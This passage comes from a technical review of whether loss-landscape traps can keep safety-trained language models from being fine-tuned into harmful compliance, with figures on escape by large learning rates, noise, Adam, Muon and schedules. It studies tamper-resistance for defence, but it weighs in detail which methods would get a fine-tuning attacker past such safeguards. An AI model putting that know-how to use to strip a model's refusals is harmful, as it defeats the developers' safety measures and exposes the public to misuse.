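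Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any fine-tuning can damage a score. If a model has random noise of scale σ in its weights, moving the weights by a distance d can lower its average score, measured from 0 to 1, by at most

d / (σ√(2π))

This limit holds for every direction, including the worst. With σ = 0.003 and d = 0.071, it is 9.4, which guarantees nothing because a score can't fall by more than 1. They estimate that their theory gives a useful guarantee only within a radius of about 0.01, and even this very short harmful run moved about seven times that far.

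The measured distances depend on the learning rate, as the two runs on Alpaca show, and the weights may have moved further than necessary. Each distance is therefore an upper limit on how far away the nearest solution is. The safety test counts refusals, and a model that has stopped refusing may still give poor answers to dangerous questions, so 0.071 is the distance to compliance in a model that already had whatever knowledge it used.

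If the knowledge is missing, the distance should be larger. The version specialised in mathematics is about 25,000 times as far away as the harmful model, which suggests how much further extensive training on a subject can move the weights. The comparison is rough because the amount of training differed enormously. None of these measurements started from a model deliberately placed in a trap, so they don't measure how far such a model would be from a harmful one.

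### What ordinary fine-tuning does to the safety basin

Harmless training data can also move a model towards the edge of its safety basin. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They chose the examples in three ways, according to the size of the gradient each one produced, and measured the basin again afterwards.

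| Training examples | VISAGE | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.5 | 2.1% |
| Medium gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% |
| Chosen at random | 57.0 | 12.7% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% |

The examples with the largest gradients also left the model's outputs closer to those of the pre-trained model and further from those of the safety-trained one. This agrees with Ji and colleagues, who call language models "elastic" and argue that further training tends to pull a model back towards its pre-trained behaviour because pre-training uses far more data than safety training. The evidence from the basins is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model can return to its pre-trained behaviour without retracing the path of safety training. That would fit the nearly perpendicular directions that Yang and colleagues measured.

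The same experiments raise doubt about whether VISAGE predicts how safe a model will be after fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B started with a lower VISAGE score than Qwen2.5-7B (67.7 against 78.5), yet after training on random examples its attack success rate was also lower (9.8% against 12.7%). The range of α was set separately for each model, so the two scores may not be comparable.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers suggests that harmless fine-tuning barely changes the loss landscape for harmful content. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) compared six models before and after such training. The losses before and after had a correlation of between 0.77 and 0.995 across a set of harmful instructions, but never above 0.55 on ordinary data. They also plotted Llama-3-8B's loss over two directions around the weights. The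 pattern of curvature differed by 1.5% for harmful content and 20% for general data.

They infer that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weight space but does not erase it. However, a correlation stays the same if every loss falls by the same amount, and a plot over two directions leaves out nearly all the others. The result supports the narrower claim that harmless fine-tuning preserves much of the shape of the nearby loss landscape for harmful behaviour, including any paths to lower loss.

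A developer could try to make the basin wider. Chen and colleagues did this by adding random noise to the weights of a small GPT-2 model throughout pre-training. After later fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model had forgotten less than a normally pre-trained one, with a loss of 3.37 rather than 3.49 on the original kind of text. But it learned the new data at almost the same speed. If the new data were harmful, a basin widened this way would help the person fine-tuning the model keep its other abilities while it learned the harmful task.

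## When has fine-tuning failed to change how a model works?

Fine-tuning can make a model do well on new data while the model keeps relying on the same features as before. Two studies that first appeared in 2022, one on image classifiers and one on text classifiers, found this pattern and related it to barriers in the loss landscape. They are the strongest natural evidence that fine-tuning can get trapped. However, the old solutions usually still worked on the new data, so the gradient did little to change them. Harmful data, in contrast, contradicts a model's refusals, so it produces a gradient that pushes the model to change.

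### A planted shortcut in image classifiers

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images that contained an artificial cue. In their version of CIFAR-10, the cue was a 3 × 3 pixel box whose position depended on the class, so a network could classify an image from the box's position alone. In CIFAR-100, the box's colour and position together encoded the class. A third dataset, Dominoes, joined each photograph to a picture of a clothing item that corresponded to the photograph's class.

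They call two models mechanistically similar if both are invariant to exactly the same changes to the input. A model is invariant to a change, such as moving the box, if its average loss is the same on the changed images as on the originals. This definition covers which features a model relies on, not how its layers compute the answer.

Lubana and colleagues trained some networks on images with boxes and others on images without, then looked for low-loss paths between them. Loss rose along the straight line, even after they matched up the networks' units. Loss stayed low along a curve with one trainable bend, but not on images with a changed box or object.

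Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains between two trained networks after allowing for symmetries, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. They prove something closer to the converse, that in a simplified network with one hidden layer, two solutions that rely on features of different complexity can't be linearly connected. The conjecture fails for some weights chosen by hand. *Git Re-Basin* describes two networks that check the same conditions in opposite orders and respond identically to every input, yet no reordering of their neurons removes the barrier between them. Lubana and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only solutions that gradient descent finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that the absence of a barrier does not guarantee that two models use the same mechanism.

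### Fine-tuning that left the shortcut in place

Lubana and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks that had learned from images with boxes, making 100 passes through images without boxes. When only some of the original images had boxes, networks fine-tuned at small and medium learning rates still relied on the box.

They also tested several kinds of fine-tuning on only 2,500 clean images. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when 70% of the original training images contained a box. In the last column, the object is replaced but the box stays, and the score is the share of images the network assigns to the class the box indicates. A network that ignores the box would score about 10%.

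| Training on 2,500 clean images | No box | Box matches class | Box in random position | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 75.8% | 98.6% | 27.7% | 78.6% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 74.9% | 98.8% | 16.3% | 91.1% |
| New last layer only | 70.9% | 95.8% | 29.9% | 65.8% |
| New last layer, then all layers | 69.6% | 87.3% | 18.7% | 72.5% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 73.2% | 69.2% | 72.3% | 8.6% |
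| Training from random weights | 47.5% | 47.4% | 47.5% | 9.7% |

Plain fine-tuning worked well when judged only on ordinary images. But in images where the box and the object disagreed, the network still classified 79% by the box after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of the original training's starting rate. Large learning rates reduced this reliance on the box, but accuracy on clean images was often poor, much as when training from random weights.

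The position of the barriers is evidence against reading this as a trap. In the longer experiment, there was no barrier between the original and fine-tuned weights when the network kept relying on the box, but there was one when it stopped. Gradient descent had therefore reached weights on the other side of a barrier. The barrier was in the loss on images with boxes, while fine-tuning was reducing the loss on images without them, so the weights did not have to climb it.

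### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

Lubana and colleagues used this pattern to design a remedy, connectivity-based fine-tuning, which deliberately puts a barrier between the new weights θ and the original weights θ₀. It minimizes the sum of three terms:

- the ordinary loss on the clean images;
- a barrier term, the average of |1 − L((1 − t)θ + tθ₀)|, where L is the loss on images with boxes and t is a random position near the middle of the line;
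- an invariance term, which brings the network's average internal representation of each class closer together for images with and without boxes.

The barrier term pushes the loss on the line between the two models towards 1. Without that limit, training could raise the loss indefinitely.

The method nearly eliminated the model's reliance on the box in CIFAR-10, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by about two or three percentage points. It does better than plain fine-tuning partly because it also uses the images with boxes.

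The effect of removing each term from the method depended on the dataset. With boxes in 70% of the original data, networks given plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 predicted the class indicated by the box in 78.6% of images with a replaced object. The method without its barrier term reduced this to 18.6%, so the invariance term accounted for most of the reduction there. On CIFAR-100, the figure was still 88.9% without the barrier term, while the full method reduced it to 21.2%. On Dominoes, removing the invariance term made some networks avoid the class that the cue indicated, which means they still relied on the cue.

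Connectivity-based fine-tuning started from the same kind of network as plain fine-tuning, used the same clean images and began with a learning rate of 0.01, one of the rates at which plain fine-tuning had failed. It removed the shortcut in only 20 passes, so the starting weights did not prevent gradient descent from removing it. Plain fine-tuning failed because its loss did not penalize the shortcut.

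### No pressure to change and barriers to change

A mechanism can survive fine-tuning without any loss barrier, as a model with two weights shows. Let s represent the object and c the box, each +1 or −1. The model outputs us + vc, and the correct answer is s. Suppose pre-training ends at u = 1 and v = 3, so the output has the same sign as c whenever s and c differ.

On images without a box, c is 0 and the output is s, which is already correct. The squared-error loss is zero, and so is the gradient. Fine-tuning can continue forever without changing v. If the images instead contain boxes in random positions, half the average squared error is

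½[(u − 1)² + v²]

This landscape is a simple bowl. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step reduces v by 10%, so v falls from 3 to below 0.3 after 22 steps. Both cases start from the same weights, and neither landscape has a barrier. They differ only in whether the data contradicts the old solution.

Lubana and colleagues ran a close equivalent of this comparison. When every original training image contained a box, the network learned nothing useful about the objects, so it could not classify clean images. Fine-tuning then changed the mechanism even at a small learning rate. They give the same explanation, that the network had to learn a new mechanism because it had none that would transfer to the new data.

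Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found something similar in small transformers in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, the paper behind the "wrapper" account of fine-tuning. They pre-trained a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could count the a's and add one. When every example followed this pattern, the model learned the shortcut and failed on strings that broke it. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its original ability to count a's.

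One result from the same experiments fits the explanation less well. When b had been very rare in pre-training, the model learned to count it only if some examples contradicted the shortcut and the learning rate was high enough. With those examples, a tenth of the pre-training rate was enough, but a hundredth was not. The smaller steps may have met an obstacle, or 10,000 of them may have been too few, and the experiment doesn't show which.

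### Text classifiers in separate clusters

The study that comes closest to finding natural traps is by Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They compared many copies of BERT that had the same pre-trained weights and training data. The copies differed only in the random order of the data and, for two of the three tasks, in the random starting weights of a new final layer. The tasks were:

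- MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another;
- QQP, where it judges whether two questions mean the same thing;
- CoLA, where it judges whether a sentence is grammatical.

Two copies were compared using the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier between any two points on the straight line connecting them. If the loss along that line goes 0.5, 0.3, 0.45, 0.3, 0.5, the ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never rises above the average of the two ends. But the convexity gap is 0.15, because the loss rises from 0.3 to 0.45 between the two low points.

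On MNLI and QQP, the copies formed two clusters, with larger gaps between clusters than within them. Juneja and colleagues then gave the models diagnostic tests that a model relying on shortcuts would fail. One test for MNLI used pairs such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", which contain the same words but mean different things.

| Task and test | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
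|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary examples | Accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI, same words but no entailment | Accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, ordinary examples | F1 score | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP, reordered words | F1 score | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, ordinary examples | Correlation with correct labels | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, sentences from other sources | Correlation with correct labels | 0.537 | 0.576 |

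The clusters differed most clearly on MNLI, where the 12 models in the smaller cluster mostly treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. The larger cluster used a better strategy but still got most of the diagnostic pairs wrong. On QQP, the clusters differed only slightly on the diagnostic test, and performance on ordinary examples better predicted which cluster a model belonged to. On CoLA, the supposed cluster contained only one of the 48 models.

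Juneja and colleagues also followed the QQP models during training. Some models near the boundary between the clusters moved to the better one, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further into it. The researchers conclude that the clusters are distinct local minima where training can get stuck.

Their own results show that the models are less confined than this suggests. They easily found curved paths of nearly constant loss between the two MNLI clusters. Training the new final layer before the rest of the model greatly reduced the gaps and removed the strong clusters. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but more pre-training, had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters. The training script also reduces the learning rate steadily towards zero, so the models would settle late in training even in a landscape without separate minima.

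The two strategies also differed by only half a percentage point of accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples, so the data put little pressure on models to change clusters. Testing whether models were trapped in a cluster would mean training those from the weaker cluster on sentence pairs that contradict their strategy. Juneja and colleagues did not do this, so their result shows only that models tend to keep a strategy that already fits the training data.

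### Later evidence from language models

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 repeat either experiment in current language models. The closest is *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (Lee, Lee and Hwang, 2026), which fine-tuned three models with eight or nine billion weights on the same tasks in English and in other languages. It used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones called an adapter. It then measured performance in each other language along the line from the English adapter to that language's adapter.

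For sentence inference and question answering, nearly all pairs were linearly connected. For mathematics, Lee and colleagues kept only the four pairs in which fine-tuning in the other language had improved on the original model, and they classed all four as disconnected. But they also count a pair as disconnected when accuracy rises steadily along the line because the English adapter starts out worse, and a steady rise is no obstacle to training. This was the case for Qwen3-8B in Bengali and Swahili. Accuracy dipped between the two ends only for Llama 3.1-8B in Bengali and Qwen3-8B in Thai.

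Training on a little relevant data removed most of these differences. Lee and colleagues trained the English adapter on 500 mathematics examples in the other language, changing only the first third of the layers. All the pairs became linearly connected except Qwen3-8B in Swahili, where the remaining rise was less steep. A short run on data that required the new skill moved the English adapters into the other adapter's basin, so their original basins had not confined them.

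In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for separate minima in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, and found none. They fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, which also makes a model's answers on other subjects worse. They varied the learning rate in several ways, including repeatedly raising and lowering it, and looked for a run that fitted the advice equally well but behaved better on other subjects. The apparent differences between runs shrank as they tested more answers. They note that the runs may have shared one minimum or reached different minima with the same behaviour.

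Small language models trained from random weights do fall into clusters with different strategies. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on sentences that fitted two grammatical rules, one based on sentence structure and the other on word order. With some mixtures of data, the 80 runs split into groups that scored near 0% or near 100% on sentences that distinguish the rules. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), which also used training data that fitted both rules, found that more complex sentences led models to the structural rule, while intermediate mixtures gave results that varied between runs.

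Fine-tuning can change a model's computation more deeply when the task requires something the model can't yet do. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) studied language models that started with low accuracy on mathematical tasks. As the models improved, they formed new circuits, which are sets of components that together perform a task. Most of the change was in the connections between components.

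### Why surviving mechanisms help an attacker

Harmful fine-tuning is more like the case where every image had contained a box, because refusals don't fit the harmful examples and so the gradient pushes against them.

A developer can't rely on the model fitting the harmful examples through a shortcut, as the letter-counting model did, and then failing on new requests. The letter-counting model kept its shortcut only because the shortcut worked on every fine-tuning example. An attacker chooses the data and can add examples on which a shortcut fails.

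Old mechanisms that persist are a bigger problem for the developer, because safety training is fine-tuning too, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that its changes may be just as shallow. *Representational Inertia* (2026) gives further evidence that earlier computations survive. Across thirteen pairs of models, the fine-tuned model returned to its earlier behaviour when it received internal activations from the version before fine-tuning.

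Retraining can quickly restore a mechanism that earlier fine-tuning damaged. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned language models on corrupted examples of a task where the model must identify which person in a sentence receives something. The damage was confined to certain attention heads, and very few passes through correct data restored the original mechanism.

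Jain and colleagues compared this kind of revival with learning from scratch. They trained small models to write stories with plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop including twists, then trained them to write twists again. A control model had never seen twists in pre-training. The table shows the two fine-tuned models that wrote as few twists as the control at the start of the last stage.

| Training steps | Suppressed, higher learning rate | Suppressed, lower learning rate | Never learned |
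|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

The models with a suppressed ability recovered it faster, but the control, which lacked the ability, caught up by 3,000 steps.

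## Do larger steps, noise, other optimizers or reinitialization free a trapped model?

A large learning rate can move gradient descent out of a sharp minimum within a few steps, but not out of a wide, gently curved one. Random noise eventually moves training out of any minimum, but this can take far longer than any real training run. Either method can also damage the pre-trained model's useful abilities. Most of the evidence comes from general optimization research, much of it on small networks, rather than from tests on trapped models.

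### Steps too large for a sharp minimum

Near a minimum with curvature c, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc, so the distance shrinks only if the learning rate η is below 2/c. Gradient descent therefore moves away from a minimum with a curvature of 100 when the learning rate is above 0.02, but converges to one with a curvature of 10 at any rate below 0.2. At a rate of 0.05, each step multiplies the distance from the sharper minimum by −4 and halves the distance from the flatter one. If the weights start 0.000001 from the sharper minimum and the curvature stays the same, they are more than 1 away after ten steps.

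With many weights, the largest curvature limits the learning rate. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* with a bowl that has curvatures of 20 and 1. Gradient descent converges at a learning rate of 0.09, but at 0.11 it diverges along the steeper direction while still converging along the other.

The height of the barrier hardly affects this kind of escape. If each step quadruples the distance from the minimum, the loss above the minimum grows 16-fold per step, so a barrier 16 times as high delays the escape by only one step. This assumes that the basin stays quadratic all the way up the barrier. To withstand large steps, a trap would need a wide basin with low curvature, not just a high barrier.

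Leaving a minimum also doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning reaches a harmful solution. The weights may land in another bad minimum, or at a point where the model no longer writes sensible text.

### Catapults and the edge of stability

Real networks often keep training at rates above 2/c, because the curvature changes as the weights move. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, found three ranges of learning rate, where c is the curvature at the start:

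- Below 2/c, the curvature barely changes at first and training converges nearby.
- Above 2/c, up to a second limit, the loss shoots up, the curvature falls, and training then converges to a flatter minimum. They call this the catapult effect.
- Beyond the second limit, the loss grows without end.

The second limit was about 12/c in their experiments with ReLU networks and exactly 4/c in a model they could solve. That model has one hidden layer of n linear units and a single training example, for which the correct output is zero. If f is the output and λ is a measure of curvature, one step gives

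new f = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

new λ = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

The table shows what these equations predict for n = 1,000, a starting output of 1, a starting curvature of 2 and a learning rate of 1.5. The stability limit for that rate is a curvature of 1.33.

| Step | Loss | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 99 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 185 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 37 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.17 |

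At first f²/n is tiny, so the curvature stays almost constant and the output roughly doubles in size at each step. Once f²/n is no longer negligible, the curvature decreases according to the second equation, and the loss falls when the curvature drops below the limit. In practical networks the whole process usually takes fewer than 100 steps.

The loss in this example rises 370-fold before it falls. Such a spike could destroy much of what a pre-trained model has learned. Lewkowycz and colleagues studied networks with random weights, which had no learned capabilities to lose.

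Networks also drift towards the stability limit without a catapult at the start. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at every step. The largest curvature rose to 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value, while the loss fluctuated but fell over the long run. They named this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the curvature rose again to the new limit of 300. With extremely small steps, the curvature of a VGG network on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

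Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) explain why training does not diverge in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, building on earlier work by Damian and colleagues. Suppose the weights bounce back and forth at a distance x along the sharpest direction, where the curvature is S. The bouncing adds about ½Sx² to the loss. Since S depends on the other weights, gradient descent also moves those weights in the direction that reduces S. When S falls below 2/η, the bouncing dies down.

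Exceeding the stability limit may therefore only move a model to a flatter part of the same valley, so large steps are a less reliable way out of a trap than they would be in a simple bowl.

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) extends these findings to language models. It estimates curvature from the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. In OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, curvature dropped early and then rose through the rest of pre-training and a later training stage, as the learning rate fell. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that curvature rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilize. Fine-tuning from a very sharp trap would then be more likely to flatten the landscape around the weights than to sharpen it.

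### How long noise takes to cross a barrier

A long enough run of lucky pushes from random batches can carry the weights over a barrier. Physicists have studied the waiting time since 1940, when Kramers calculated how long a jostled particle stays in a well. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) applies the result to training. For weak noise,

expected time ≈ A · exp(ΔL / T)

Here ΔL is the height of the lowest pass out of the minimum, measured from the bottom, T is the noise level, and A depends on the curvature at the minimum and at the pass.

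The expected escape time grows exponentially with the ratio of barrier to noise. A ratio of 5 multiplies A by 148, and a ratio of 20 multiplies it by about 485 million. If A is ten steps, the expected times are about 1,500 steps and 4.9 billion steps. The waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so a run that has already waited a long time is no closer to escaping (*From Quantum Tunneling to Classical Optimization through Instantons*, 2026). A run of 10,000 steps has a 99.9% chance of escape in the first case and about one chance in 485,000 in the second. Starting many runs in parallel does not reduce the total number of steps needed.

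The noise level T depends on the learning rate η. In *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) showed that T is ησ²/2 if each component of the gradient has random error with variance σ². Halving the learning rate therefore squares the exponential factor, so a factor of 148 becomes about 22,000. They proved upper and lower bounds of this exponential form on the time to reach the lowest minimum. The prediction also closely matched the average times in their tests on a function of two variables with three minima, with 500 runs at each learning rate.

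In that test, some runs first fell into a deeper minimum on the other side, and the time they needed to climb out dominated the average. The exponent therefore reflected that climb rather than the barrier on the direct route. Noise strong enough to free a model from one trap can also move it into another that is harder to escape.

When there are many weights, even the height of the lowest pass can be a poor guide to the escape time. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) interprets grokking, the delayed learning of a general solution, as an escape of this kind. The lowest path had a calculated barrier of about 0.003, but the networks behaved as if it were about 0.15. The paper attributes the difference to the number of dimensions. The factor A contains the square root of the ratio of the product of all the curvatures at the pass to the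 product of those at the minimum. If the pass is 10% more sharply curved than the minimum in each of 1,000 directions, the expected time grows by a factor of about 5 × 10²⁰, because the weights rarely find such a narrow exit. A pass that is wider than the minimum shortens the expected time in the same way.

The noise in real training also differs from the steady jostling that Kramers assumed. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reviews three differences:

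- The noise tends to be stronger along sharply curved directions, which helps training leave sharp minima.
- It may include rare, very large jumps, which carry the weights out in one step.
- Its strength depends on the loss, which can make the escape time grow as a power of the ratio between the loss at the pass and the loss at the minimum, not exponentially.

The third difference would weaken a trap in particular. Suppose the exponent is 10 and the barrier is 1 unit high. For a good minimum with a loss of 0.1, the loss at the top of the barrier is 11 times the loss at the minimum, which gives a factor of about 26 billion. For a trap with a harmful loss of 3, the ratio is only 1.33 and the factor is about 18. High loss makes gradients noisy, so under this theory training escapes a high-loss minimum much more easily than a low-loss one behind an equally high barrier. Nobody has tested this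 for language models that refuse harmful requests.

### Does Langevin noise make traps easy to defeat?

Rosati and colleagues dismiss bad local minima as a safeguard partly because stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics can escape them, which they say makes the approach "easy to defeat". This method adds random noise to every step on purpose:

θ_new = θ − ηg + √(2η/β) ξ

Here g is the gradient on a batch, ξ is a vector of independent random numbers and 1/β is the noise level. With small steps and enough time, the chance of finding the weights near a given point becomes proportional to exp(−βL). A run with weak noise therefore spends most of its time at low loss, wherever it started.

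Rosati and colleagues cite Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, who proved how many steps are enough. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number is proportional to

β(d + β) / (λ*ε⁴)

where d is the number of weights, ε sets the accuracy and λ* is the spectral gap, which measures how fast the process forgets its starting point. High barriers make the gap tiny. Raginsky and colleagues acknowledge that an exponential dependence on β is unavoidable when there are several minima. *Global Convergence of Langevin Dynamics Based Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization* (2017) points out that their estimate of the gap also shrinks exponentially with the number of weights.

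Stronger noise shortens the expected escape time, but it raises the loss. In a bowl-shaped basin, each weight eventually adds half the noise level to the average loss. For a model with eight billion weights, keeping the increase below 1 requires a noise level below 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even a barrier of 0.01 is then at least 40 million times the noise level, so the expected escape time is longer than any physical timescale.

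This calculation is too pessimistic for a short run, because the flat directions respond slowly to the noise. One could also begin with strong noise and reduce it later, but *From Quantum Tunneling to Classical Optimization through Instantons* notes that such a schedule is hard to design without prior knowledge of the function. While the noise is strong, it can carry the weights to higher loss and weakens the influence of the gradient, as Furman and colleagues observe.

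The other work that Rosati and colleagues cite, by Tzen, Liang and Raginsky (2018), supports the same conclusion by proving that Langevin dynamics can stay close to a local minimum for a potentially exponential time. The theory therefore supports the claim that a model eventually escapes, but not that it escapes easily.

It does not show that traps would hold, either. The long waits occur only if every route out has a high barrier, and nobody has demonstrated such barriers around a large language model. If a path leads to lower harmful loss without the loss first rising, training does not need a lucky fluctuation to escape.

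### What other optimizers change

Each optimizer has its own stability limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues derived the limits for two kinds of momentum, and Kalra and colleagues derived one for Adam, the most common optimizer for language models. The table gives these limits for a momentum setting of m, without weight decay, along with the largest stable learning rate when m is 0.9.

| Method | Largest stable curvature | Largest stable rate at curvature 100 |
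|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 2/η | 0.020 |
| Ordinary momentum | (2 + 2m)/η | 0.038 |
| Nesterov momentum | (2 + 2m)/((1 + 2m)η) | 0.014 |
| Adam | (2/η)(1 + m)/(1 − m) | 0.38, for curvature after rescaling |

One optimizer can escape a minimum that traps another at the same learning rate. Ordinary curvature doesn't determine whether Adam escapes, because Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. A steady gradient of 0.000001 therefore produces almost as large a step as a steady gradient of 1.

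Adam helps a lot on a plateau, where plain gradient descent slows down in proportion to the gradient. It helps less when random variation between batches is much larger than the average gradient, because it then takes large steps in mostly random directions. At a true local minimum, Adam has no built-in mechanism for crossing the barrier. Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, adjusts its steps to the local curvature and moves towards flatter regions where it can take larger steps.

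Second-order methods use the curvature directly. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, so it reaches the bottom of a quadratic bowl in one step, even if the curvature differs greatly between directions. But it can also move toward a saddle point. In the toy model with loss ½(ab − 1)², which has a saddle at a = b = 0, gradient descent moves away from the saddle when it starts at a = b = 0.01. Newton's method moves both weights to about −0.000002, because dividing by a negative curvature reverses the direction of the step. Practical second-order optimizers avoid this by using approximations of the curvature that are never negative. Rosati and colleagues argue that errors in such approximations leave these optimizers partly dependent on the curvature.

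Muon evens out its updates, so the weights also move in directions with weak gradients. It also tends to reach different solutions from AdamW, a version of Adam that steadily shrinks the weights. Zhang and colleagues explain that AdamW's shrinkage limits the size of the largest single weight, while Muon's limits how much a weight matrix can stretch its input. In wide two-layer networks, the two sets of solutions can overlap when the shrinkage is weak and become separate when it is strong.

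Because of these differences, a failed run with one optimizer is poor evidence about how another would do. The tests of SOPHON therefore included several optimizers, and later tests of language-model safeguards varied the learning rate. But adaptive, second-order and matrix-based methods mostly speed up slow descents, so they weaken the claim that fine-tuning would be slow much more than the claim that no downhill path exists.

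Learning-rate schedules can combine some of these effects. A high rate early in training adds noise and can push the weights out of a sharp minimum, while a low rate later lets them settle. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) notes that a schedule can be designed to trigger catapults. Kwok and colleagues found that image classifiers were less likely to end up in different basins after a small disturbance if training raised the learning rate slowly at the start or used larger batches. Adam and weight decay made a change of basin more likely.

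### The cost of leaving the pre-trained basin

Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, tested whether a learning rate schedule can take a model out of its basin and still keep the benefits of pre-training. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks, pre-trained on ImageNet, for three other image tasks. They then repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, saving a network after each cycle. They considered two networks to be in the same basin if accuracy did not dip along the straight line between their weights.

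When the learning rate had low peaks, the first and fifth networks were in the same basin. With high peaks and long cycles, accuracy dipped clearly between them, so the later networks had left the basin. However, test accuracy fell with every cycle while training accuracy rose or stayed at its maximum, and the fall was largest for the networks that left. They were fitting the training images more closely and losing what pre-training had taught them about images in general.

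A language model that left a trap in this way might reproduce the harmful training examples but handle new harmful requests badly. Sadrtdinov and colleagues do not claim that such poor generalization is inevitable. Their schedules used only data for the new task, and they leave open whether a method that also accounts for the original task could leave the basin more successfully.

Kalra and colleagues found a case where leaving the basin helped. They counted a step as leaving the basin if it raised the pre-training loss. They trained OLMo-2 7B on a billion tokens of mathematics and general web text, mixed in different proportions. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was usually highest outside the basin, with mostly mathematical data and a high learning rate. But accuracy on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, was highest inside it. A mixture with about 60% web text was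 a good compromise between the two.

The damage is therefore mainly to abilities that the new data does not exercise. Someone who wants a narrow harmful behaviour may tolerate this, but the damage is more likely to impair a capability that draws on broad scientific knowledge.

Large steps can harm a model's general abilities even when they don't take it out of its basin. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four language models with a billion weights each to follow instructions. At the same training loss, models trained with higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had moved further from those of the original model.

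A larger step can move the weights further without lowering the loss more. Suppose a one-dimensional quadratic loss has a curvature of 100 and a gradient of 1. A step with a learning rate of η lowers the loss by η − 50η². Rates of 0.005 and 0.015 both lower it by 0.00375, but the second moves the weight three times as far. Likewise, Rofin and colleagues found that during the first 100 steps of fine-tuning, the change in the representations grew in proportion to the step size, while the improvement in loss grew more slowly.

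Smaller steps reduce the damage from fine-tuning but do not always prevent it. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) found that an image model fine-tuned at lower learning rates forgot less, but after fitting the new data it was still much less robust than a model with different pre-training.

How a developer pre-trains the model also affects how much general ability it loses in fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that, at a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, models lost more general ability the longer they had been pre-trained. At high rates, very long pre-training also worsened results on the fine-tuning task. Rofin and colleagues trace this to the falling learning rate at the end of pre-training, which lets the curvature rise. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic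 Forgetting* (2026) supports their account with models of 60 million weights, in which a higher peak rate or a shorter final decay during pre-training improved the balance between learning new data and forgetting old data.

Chen and colleagues found that the basin around a model widened as pre-training went on, and they suggest that extra training could protect a model against later damage. This is hard to reconcile with the work on overtrained models, because that work also found growing sensitivity to random noise. The learning-rate schedule may explain some of the difference.

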